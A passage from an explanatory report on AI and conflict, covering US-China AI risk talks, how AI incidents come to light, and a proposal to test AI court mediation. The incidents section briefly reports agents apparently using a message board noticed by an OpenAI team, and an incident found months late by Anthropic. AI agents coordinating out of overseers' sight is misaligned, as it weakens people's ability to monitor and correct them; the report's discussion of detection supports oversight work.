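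There is some reason to expect the talks to last. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find that the two governments have kept up such contacts when the meetings were regular, both sides found them useful and the subject was narrow. Their model is a standing agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea.

But the governments have so far agreed mainly to measures that are safe even if the other side cheats, such as answering the telephone. Neither has accepted a limit such as stopping the training of its best models, which could leave it permanently behind if its rival secretly continued. This is the usual commitment problem. The evidence from 2026 is that rivals can agree to talk about a shared danger while they compete, but there is little sign yet that they can agree to limit the competition itself.

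### Incidents and silence

These cases are a poor guide to how often AI causes conflict, because people learn of them only when something goes wrong and somebody notices. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed an incident from January 2026. After finding it in August, the company searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled the July security problem did not know how much this mattered. Other developers may not have looked, or may have kept quiet about what they found.

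Successes are even harder to see. Nobody files a report when two neighbours ask a chatbot what a court would probably decide and then settle, or when an official reads an AI summary of a rival's position and drops a threat. The number of known incidents could therefore rise in a year when AI prevented more conflicts than it caused.

One way to test whether AI reduces conflict would be to introduce AI mediation in some courts before others, then count how many disputes reach a judge and how many come back within a few years. Vollaard used the same kind of comparison to study theft in Dutch cities. It would be better evidence than national figures for killings, lawsuits or war deaths alone, which change for many other reasons. The method could work for disputes over rent, debt and divorce, but not for the rivalry between the United States and China, because there is no other pair of superpowers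 to compare them with.
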